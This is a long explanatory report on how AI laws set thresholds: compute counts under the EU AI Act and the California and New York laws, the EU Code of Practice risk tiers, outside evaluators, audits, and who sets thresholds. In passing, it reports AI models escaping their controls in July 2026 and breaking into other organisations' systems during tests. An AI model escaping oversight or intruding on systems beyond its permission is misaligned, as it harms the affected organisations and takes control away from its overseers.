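InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on TechCrunch, says that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies. One likely reason is that companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 1/16. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 16. If the other splits it into two tokens with a probability of 1/4 each, its perplexity is 4, although it predicted the word no better.

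Pachocki also accepts that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so nobody else can verify them. An outside body could solve the comparison problem by testing every model on the same unpublished text and counting characters instead of tokens, but the companies would have to give it access to their models' probabilities.

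## Why do AI laws use computing power as a threshold?

OpenAI's proposed thresholds use a measure that companies can't yet compare with one another. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States had already chosen a cruder measure that companies can compare, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as a single addition or multiplication. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, or 1 followed by 25 zeros, and the usual American threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26.

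Lawmakers set these thresholds to decide which models and companies have to follow their rules. Crossing one doesn't make a model AGI, and the lawmakers didn't claim that it would.

### The EU's definition

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act sets out when a general-purpose model is classified as having "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It also qualifies if the European Commission decides that its abilities or impact are equivalent.

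The pass mark therefore depends on what other companies have built. Suppose the best model scores 80 on an agreed test this year and 95 next year. The same model scoring 80 in both years would match the best this year and be well behind next year. The definition also doesn't specify which tests to use or how close a score has to be to count as a match.

EU law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP of computing power to train it. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. Developers can know this before training starts because they plan and reserve computing power in advance.

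The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which aren't legally binding, put the burden of proof on the developer and suggest benchmark results as evidence. A company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and produced a model no better than GPT-4 would have a strong case. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model, so refusing dangerous requests wouldn't help the case for a model that equals the best. The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument.

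The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria, which begin with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the training data, the computing power and the kinds of input and output. The European Commission's *Recital 111* also mentions how many people and businesses use the model, how autonomous it is, and which tools it can use. These criteria are much closer to what people mean by a powerful model than a FLOP count is, but they have no weights or pass marks, so a developer would struggle to predict the outcome.

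Lawmakers also had to define "general-purpose". The Commission concedes in its guidelines that nobody can list precisely the tasks a general model must manage, a problem it shares with researchers who define AGI. It uses a second compute threshold instead. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce language, or make images or video from text. The Commission allows exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train.

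### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate the figure for a typical language model before training it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is there because a model does roughly two operations per parameter to process each token, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is

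6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is more than three times the EU's threshold but only about a third of the American one. Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10^25 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a real model of about this size.

The guidelines also allow a developer to calculate the total FLOP from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed they reached. Ten thousand chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The two methods use different records, so an inspector could check one against the other, which is simpler than any check available for a benchmark of general ability.

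The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. An error of that size wouldn't matter for the 400-billion-parameter model, whose true figure would be between 2.5 and 4.7 × 10^25. It could matter for a developer that reports 9 × 10^24, since the true figure might be nearly 1.2 × 10^25.

Deciding which operations to count is harder. The guidelines count later training stages and the computation used to generate private training data with another model, even data the developer discards. They exclude safety tests, failed experiments that yielded only knowledge, and the training of the larger "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs.

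These rules can decide a case. Suppose a developer distils the 400-billion-parameter model into one with 100 billion parameters.

| Operation | FLOP | Counted for the small model? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the large model | 3.6 × 10^25 | No |
| Having the large model write 10 trillion tokens of text | 8 × 10^24 | Yes, unless the text is public |
| Training the small model on that text | 6 × 10^24 | Yes |

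The small model's total is 1.4 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. If the developer publishes the text, the same model's total drops to 6 × 10^24, which is under it. The Commission makes this exception because public machine-written text is hard to tell from other public text, but the exception also lets developers stay below the threshold without making a weaker model.

### What the American laws cover

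The American threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, because a much smaller model might be dangerous in that field. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state lawmakers kept the 10^26 threshold.

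The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers "frontier models", defined as models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Companies that train these models are "frontier developers", and the act places more duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million.

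New York's RAISE Act originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to JD Supra. The original version also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train, which SB 53 doesn't mention explicitly. Amendments in 2026 replaced the spending condition with a revenue condition identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

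| Rule | Models covered | Company condition | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP unless the developer proves an exception, plus any the Commission designates | None | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 | Above 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force |
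| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

New York's change from a spending condition to a revenue condition lets some companies that train frontier models avoid the heavier duties. At the speed in the hardware example, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. Nearly any company that trained one frontier model would therefore have met the original spending condition. Under the revenue condition, a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing can train the same model and have only the lighter duties. Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford paperwork, but it has little to do with how dangerous the company's model is.

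Companies that only use other developers' models aren't frontier developers under the New York law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. This excludes thousands of small businesses, and also any firm that makes an existing model much more capable by building a better harness around it, as Strands Agents says it did with Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3.

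The EU does cover some companies that change another developer's model. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the rough test is whether the change uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Very few companies could afford that much computing power, and training away a model's refusals would take far less.

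The laws also differ on unreleased models. California's law applies to anyone who has "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model (quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*), so a company can be covered without releasing anything. The EU's rules are written for models placed on the market, but *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that they may reach unreleased models too. Whether the laws cover these models matters more now that companies use their best models internally for months, as METR found at Anthropic.

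### The case for computing power

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two policy researchers, made the best-known case for computing power thresholds in 2024. Training with more computing power generally produces a more capable model, and more capable models can do more harm. A developer knows early how much computing power is involved, and an outsider with access to its records can check the amount. Large amounts of computing power are also expensive, so a high threshold mostly spares academics and small companies. Heim and Koessler recommend using computing power only as a first filter, to identify models that deserve a closer look. They say the developer's obligations should then depend on tests of the model itself.

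Timing seems a particularly strong argument for compute thresholds. A benchmark needs a model that is at least partly trained, and by then a dangerous model may already exist. Developers can also influence a benchmark result by choosing the harness or the run, but those choices don't change the number of training operations.

Compute is easy to check only for people who can see the developer's records, and outsiders usually have to estimate it. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI often works backwards from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In a trial on models whose compute was known, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, which put the model over the EU's 10^25 threshold when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Epoch AI also found 22 models that it thought were below 10^25 but couldn't confidently rule out as exceeding it. A regulator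 that relied on public information would have the same problem.

### GPT-5 and the case against

Sara Hooker, who led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that the relationship between computing power and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for fixed thresholds to work. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training, such as distilling a large model into a small one or letting a finished model reason for longer, which uses computing power after training.

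GPT-5 is a good test of this argument. Epoch AI's researchers concluded in 2025 that it had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier. They explained that OpenAI had found it could improve its models more cheaply by training them to reason than by making the initial training run bigger. But GPT-5 was the better model, so ranking the two by computing power puts them in the wrong order. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, OpenAI reported about 86% for GPT-5 and 71% for GPT-4.5.

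Epoch AI's rough estimate of the computing power used to train GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-5 would have needed less than a sixth of that to fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25, which is unlikely, so EU law very probably presumes that both models have high-impact capabilities. The threshold of 10^26 in American state laws is more likely to separate the two models. Both fall below it on the same estimate, but if the estimate is too low by Epoch AI's average error, GPT-4.5 took about 1.4 × 10^26, and a state law could cover GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, the stronger model.

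A computing threshold doesn't have to track capability as closely when it is used to regulate companies rather than individual models. Once OpenAI has trained any model with more than 10^26 operations, it is a frontier developer under California's law and must meet the company-wide duties, even if its most capable product is a smaller model.

The objection about reasoning time is harder to answer. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness depended heavily on its reasoning effort, but its training compute was the same at every setting. Any threshold based on training compute therefore treats all the settings alike. A regulator could ask for results at the highest setting, but it would then be testing abilities as well as counting operations.

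Efficiency gains cause a different problem, and how serious it is depends on what the threshold is for. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a developer could match GPT-4 three years later with about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the EU's threshold. This would be consistent with the EU's own definition, which covers the most advanced models, because a model that only equals GPT-4 would no longer be one of them. But an ability that is dangerous in itself, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, remains dangerous after other models have moved ahead. A definition that follows the leading models will eventually stop covering models with that ability, just when many more people can afford to train them.

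A compute threshold also gives developers a reason to keep their compute count low, whereas they normally want high benchmark scores. They can train a less capable model, which a regulator might not mind, or shift to work that isn't counted, such as publishing synthetic data or giving the finished model more time to reason. I expect this shift to become more common if the duties become expensive, although there is no public evidence so far that any company has done it.

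### Who wants the number changed

EU lawmakers expected the 10^25 threshold to go out of date, and the Commission is supposed to amend it when necessary to keep up with more efficient methods and hardware. It hasn't done so. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed other parts of the AI Act in July, but the Commission's official copy of the Act still gave the same threshold in late November.

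The number of models above the threshold has grown quickly. Epoch AI counted 33 up to about mid-2025, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, and that it hadn't committed to doing so.

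*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. Epoch AI lists two models from the French company Mistral, Large at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Large 2 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A new threshold of 2 × 10^25 would exempt only Large, while 2.5 × 10^25 would exempt both. Yoshua Bengio, who has no obvious commercial reason to want weaker rules, also supported a revision, so the case for one doesn't depend on national interests, although any particular number will suit some companies better than others.

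Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would exclude most of the models it now covers. Epoch AI gives numerical estimates for 25 of the 33 models it lists, and only Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26. The change would save the EU a lot of paperwork, but the EU would depend much more on designating models one at a time.

Lawmakers could instead set the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run so far. In mid-2025 the largest was Grok-3's, at 4.6 × 10^26, so the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25, and six of the 25 models would have been at or above it. The number of covered models would stay manageable, and the rule would fit the EU's idea of the "most advanced models". However, a developer couldn't know in advance whether its model would be covered, because that would depend on how much computing power its rivals had used, which they usually keep secret.

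Hooker wanted thresholds that change over time, combined with other measures of risk. The AI Act already allows for both, because the Commission can amend the threshold and the criteria for designation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) reported, based on an account of an internal note, that the Commission had prioritized a review of the compute threshold for the year but postponed work on the systemic-risk criteria. The Commission may therefore set a new threshold soon without having a better way to assess the models above and below it.

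### Laws that name AGI or superintelligence

A few American lawmakers have named AGI itself instead of a quantity of computing power. The US defence authorisation act for 2026 directs the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, whose work includes studying technologies that could lead to AGI. A vague idea of AGI does little harm there, because the committee can prepare for several possible meanings and no company gains or loses a right if the committee picks the wrong one.

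In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a federal testing programme and doesn't appear to have become law. Their bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, three features:

- it can work by itself for long periods in open-ended environments, towards broad objectives;
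- it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks;
- it could potentially change or improve itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control.

The first feature is the easiest to test because METR's time horizons already offer a rough measure, though a regulator would still have to decide how long counts as "long". The second has the same gaps as the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter. A regulator could fill them by naming the tasks and testing a sample of adults, as Google DeepMind's researchers propose.

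The third is nearly untestable as written. An experiment can show that a model has escaped its controls, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the model could never escape, and "potentially" and "plausibly" set a very low standard of proof. The phrase about easy modification makes testing even harder. Two ordinary settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, so testers would have to consider every simple change someone might make to a system, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

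The bill's definition of superintelligence requires all three features, so a system that outperformed people at everything but couldn't alter itself wouldn't qualify, however dangerous it was. The senators seem to have realized that developers couldn't apply this definition to their own systems. Their bill covers "advanced" AI systems, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and has officials decide whether a system is superintelligent after they have examined it.

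## Who decides under the law that a capability threshold has been crossed?

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal have proposed that officials decide whether a system is superintelligent. The laws now in force in the EU and California deal with a similar question, whether a model has become dangerously capable, and they let its developer decide first. The developer writes its own thresholds and tests its own models against them. Public authorities can then check its work, and the EU can check much more of it than California can.

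### Risk tiers under the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies a procedure for deciding and sets out what companies promise when they sign its safety chapter. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they are complying with the Act, although signing isn't conclusive proof. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, according to the Italian news report *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* (Punto Informatico).

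Each signatory writes a safety framework that divides a risk into tiers according to what a model can do. For cyberattacks, a model in a low tier might be able to exploit known flaws, while one in a high tier might break into a well-defended network without help. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The signatory also lists the safeguards that each tier requires and estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far.

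The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in testing, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. Suppose a tier begins at 60% on a test, and the signatory's tests have underestimated past models by up to 8 percentage points. With a sensible margin, the signatory would treat a score of 52% as reaching the tier. If the risk isn't acceptable, the signatory has promised not to go on developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced the risk.

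Signatories to the Code must set tiers for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework three months before the Code came out, but as a signatory it must define a tier for manipulation in the framework it gives to EU officials. The Code doesn't say how high that tier should be, so OpenAI could choose one that its models are unlikely to reach soon, if it can justify the choice.

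### Outside evaluators under the Code

Before a signatory sells a new model, it normally has to use both its own team and qualified outside evaluators. It chooses the evaluators and explains its choice to the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It also has to give them adequate computing power and, where appropriate, access to the model's hidden reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. That version matters because safeguards can hide a model's ability to help with an attack. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

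A signatory can skip outside evaluation if the new model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, for instance after a public call that was open for 20 working days, but it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty. Some exception is reasonable because few people can test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, but a company in a hurry has little reason to search hard.

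The evaluators only advise, and the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. It tells the AI Office how, if at all, the evaluators' findings affected its decision. It also sends the Office a report on each model with all the relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant test. The random selection makes it harder for the company to show only flattering examples. The public may get only a summary.

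Outsiders have a stronger position after a model is released. The signatory has to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days. When Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report on the company's research, METR had no such guarantee.

### What the AI Office can test for itself

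The AI Office doesn't have to accept a developer's conclusions. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million.

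According to the copy of the law in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, the Office can test a model when it can't tell from the developer's documents whether the developer is following the rules. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) describes the access the European Commission can demand from a developer, which can include the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the computers it runs on, and everything an employee of the developer can see. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the tests, so that it can't collect the test questions and train its next model on them.

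The Commission chooses any outside experts and presumably pays them. It has to consider whether they have contracted with the developer or its rivals in at least the previous 12 months. A developer can object to an expert but can't pick a replacement. These rules make the experts more independent than the Code makes a company's own evaluators. They may also make experienced people harder to find, because many people who know how to test these models have worked for the companies that make them.

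In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. To do this, it must have initial evidence that the developer has broken the law, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage. The regulation doesn't define either condition in terms of a test score. The law sets no threshold for cyber capability, so officials who thought a model was too capable at cyberattacks would have to argue that its developer had failed to assess or reduce the risk properly.

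### The first requests for information

So far the AI Office has mostly requested information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates the first formal requests to 24 August and says they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models in use, and the other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

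In October the EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) links the requests to the summer's incidents, in which both companies' models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The companies had already volunteered some documents, but the Office found these insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post summarising the Euronews report. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a German report from the same month, says the Commission had not found a violation or imposed a penalty.

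Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents at all. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research or development before putting them on the market. Four members of the European Parliament say this leaves people unprotected during testing. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replies that the law applies from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU's market (*EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, The New Indian Express).

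If Regnier is right, the law applies to an unreleased model only once something has gone wrong. That would be too late for a threshold meant to prevent loss of control. The Code is broader, because its signatories promise to assess risks throughout development, but it is voluntary.

The Office may also struggle to use its powers. According to The New Indian Express, the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after the US government restricted its export, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. The Office's right to demand access is less useful when another government can forbid the company to grant it. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, also thinks the Office's staff of about 125 is far too small.

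In the interview reported by cash.ch, Virkkunen suggested a much simpler rule, that a company shouldn't put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous. OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. The Code would allow that release if the safeguards made the remaining risk acceptable, so Virkkunen's rule is stricter than the one her officials apply. It would also penalise candid developers, because a developer could avoid the ban by describing its model as less dangerous.

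### Holding a developer to its words in California and New York

California passed SB 53 after its governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. An analysis for the State Assembly calls SB 53 "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The law firm Steptoe points out that earlier proposals would have required outside audits but the final law doesn't.

Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). It must update the framework every year and report its risk assessments to the state, according to ZwillGen (2025). The developer must also follow its published framework and may not make materially misleading statements about whether it has done so. The state's attorney general enforces these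 requirements in court, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

These duties make a specific promise legally riskier than a vague one, so a cautious lawyer would recommend vague wording. If a framework says that an outside laboratory will test every model that reaches a certain threshold, a developer that skips one test has broken the law, whereas it is hard to imagine what would violate a promise to "consider" outside testing.

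Developers can also put their stricter promises in a document other than the framework they publish to comply with SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written frameworks for regulators that are separate from their better-known safety policies. The attorney general could probably enforce only the SB 53 framework, though a false statement in another document might still count as misleading.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster reports that amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so damage to its reputation would probably hurt it more than the fine.

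New York, unlike California, also has an office dedicated to the law, within its Department of Financial Services. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) say in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that this office can make rules. It might use them to require more precise frameworks, but according to the law firm Davis Polk, developers still set the thresholds themselves.

### Raising a threshold before a release

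These laws leave much to the developer, as a hypothetical case shows. A company states in its framework that it will restrict access to any model that completes at least 50% of a set of simulated network attacks. Its new model completes 56%. On 1 March the company raises the threshold to 70%, and on 15 March it releases the model to everyone.

| Date | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The company approves the new threshold and records how and why it changed |
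| 8 March | The AI Office must have the full new framework by now, within five working days |
| 15 March | The model goes on sale, and the full report on it is due at the AI Office |
| 31 March | California's 30-day deadline for publishing the new framework and the reasons for the change |
| 5 April | The latest date for the full EU report, if the AI Office accepts an interim one first |

The AI Office would have had a week to react before the release, and might not see the full test results until three weeks afterward. In the interim report, the company would at least have to explain why it considered the risk acceptable. Californians might not read about the new threshold until the model had been on sale for 16 days.

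The Code lets signatories update their frameworks, so a developer can still adjust its tolerance for risk just before a decision about release. The Code requires the developer to justify the adjustment and makes it visible to the AI Office. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is therefore not quite right to argue that fixed tiers prevent such adjustments.

The AI Office could challenge the new threshold itself. It could ask why 70% is safe when 50% was the limit in February, and if the answers were inadequate, it could run the attacks itself or appoint experts to do so. The company might have a good answer, for example that a fifth of the simulated networks had a flaw that made them far too easy. One way to check would be to run older models through the corrected test and see whether their scores also fell. Another would be to ask whether the company would have looked for the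 flaw if its new model had scored 46%, which is below the old limit.

California's attorney general would have a much weaker case. The company followed the framework in force on the day of the release, and SB 53 doesn't limit how high a threshold can be. The attorney general could act if the company had released the model first and changed the framework afterwards, since it would have broken its own rule in between. Also, if the company told the public that it had better evidence while its managers wrote to each other that 50% would delay the launch, its explanation might count as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

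Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic published the change and its reasons, and no regulator appears to have challenged it.

### Audits, an accord and evaluators inside the companies

Several American proposals would have someone other than the developer check the developer's work. They differ in who picks the checker, who pays, how much the checker can see, and what happens after a bad result.

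Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor who reads a company's internal records can find out whether it ran the tests it promised, which outsiders in California can't. But developers release models every few months, so an annual audit can come too late. In the hypothetical case, an auditor who arrived in December would be nine months late. If developers hire and pay their auditors, as companies do for their accounts, an auditor who wants the job again next year has some reason to be lenient. The company that raised its threshold to 70% would also pass an audit against its own framework, provided it had done the paperwork.

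California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would reward developers for accepting outside checks. The attorney general would approve private organisations, which would set standards and certify developers that met them. Each organisation would decide what access it needed. A certified developer would have a defence against lawsuits over harm caused by its model, as long as it kept its certificate. This is a stronger incentive than a $1 million fine, because a single disaster could lead to billions of dollars in claims. But developers could choose the most lenient certifier, and certifiers that depended on their fees could compete to be lenient. To prevent this, the attorney general would have to be willing to withdraw approval from a popular certifier.

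AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would regulate the auditors. They would have to register with a state agency and follow rules on conflicts of interest, and the public could report misconduct. The bill wouldn't require any developer to hire an auditor, and it wouldn't assign auditors or define what they may see. It also wouldn't penalize a developer that failed an audit, though a dishonest auditor might lose business. Its rules would be most useful alongside a law like Illinois's.

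The only federal arrangement is a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court, so a bad audit would have consequences only if the company's board, its customers or the White House chose to act. In a voluntary audit, the company also normally picks and pays the auditor and decides what to show them.

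Two weeks earlier, Dario Amodei had committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see a threshold change while managers were still discussing it, much earlier than an auditor or the AI Office would. METR's unpaid review of Anthropic's internal data gives some idea of how this works. In that review, Anthropic had the final say over what evidence METR published. Embedded evaluators have no legal power to stop a release, and a company can end a voluntary arrangement at any time.

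All these checks would be stronger if the evaluator could report directly to a regulator. The EU's arrangement comes closest, because the Commission appoints its own experts and can act on what they find.

### Should a public body set the thresholds?

Developers know the most about their models. They see results months before anyone else, and they found many of the errors in the tests this field relies on. They can also change a threshold in a week, whereas by late November 2026 the EU still hadn't updated its computing threshold from 2024. A legal threshold for cyberattacks could easily have gone out of date too, given how fast models' scores on security tests have risen.

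The science is also unsettled. Samwald and colleagues call the search for effective safety methods "an evolving challenge" and want regulators to recognise alternatives that work at least as well. If officials had fixed a single test and it had turned out to be a bad one, every developer would have been working towards it.

The first argument against delegation is the conflict of interest. A developer that sets its threshold slightly higher can sell its model sooner, while most of the harm from a mistake would fall on other people. Even honest developers may together accept too much risk. Suppose ten companies each accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is then about 1% a year and nearly 10% over a decade. Nobody would have decided that this total was acceptable, even though each company might defend its own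 figure.

Separate thresholds are also hard to compare because companies define the same danger differently, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with AI that speeds up AI research. If one company had crossed its threshold and another hadn't, a regulator would still know little about which company was more dangerous. OpenAI has complained about this problem, and its proposal for common thresholds would give individual developers less choice in setting them.

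Governments have discussed setting thresholds themselves. In May 2024, after a summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work together on thresholds for severe AI risks. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called on governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. No such agreement appears to be in place. Bengio also helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code, which lets companies set their own tiers, so he presumably thinks international red lines and company-set tiers are compatible.

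A public body and developers can share the decision. The public body could decide how much risk of a given harm is acceptable, because that depends on what society will tolerate, and developers could propose the tests and scores that correspond to that level of risk. The public body would still need enough technical staff to tell whether a proposed score was reasonable. Otherwise the developer's choice of test would determine whether the threshold had been crossed, much as it does now.

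The AI Office receives the full framework of every company that has signed the Code. As a first step, it could compare their tiers for cyberattacks and ask the company with the highest tier to explain why it is higher than the others. This would not require a new law.
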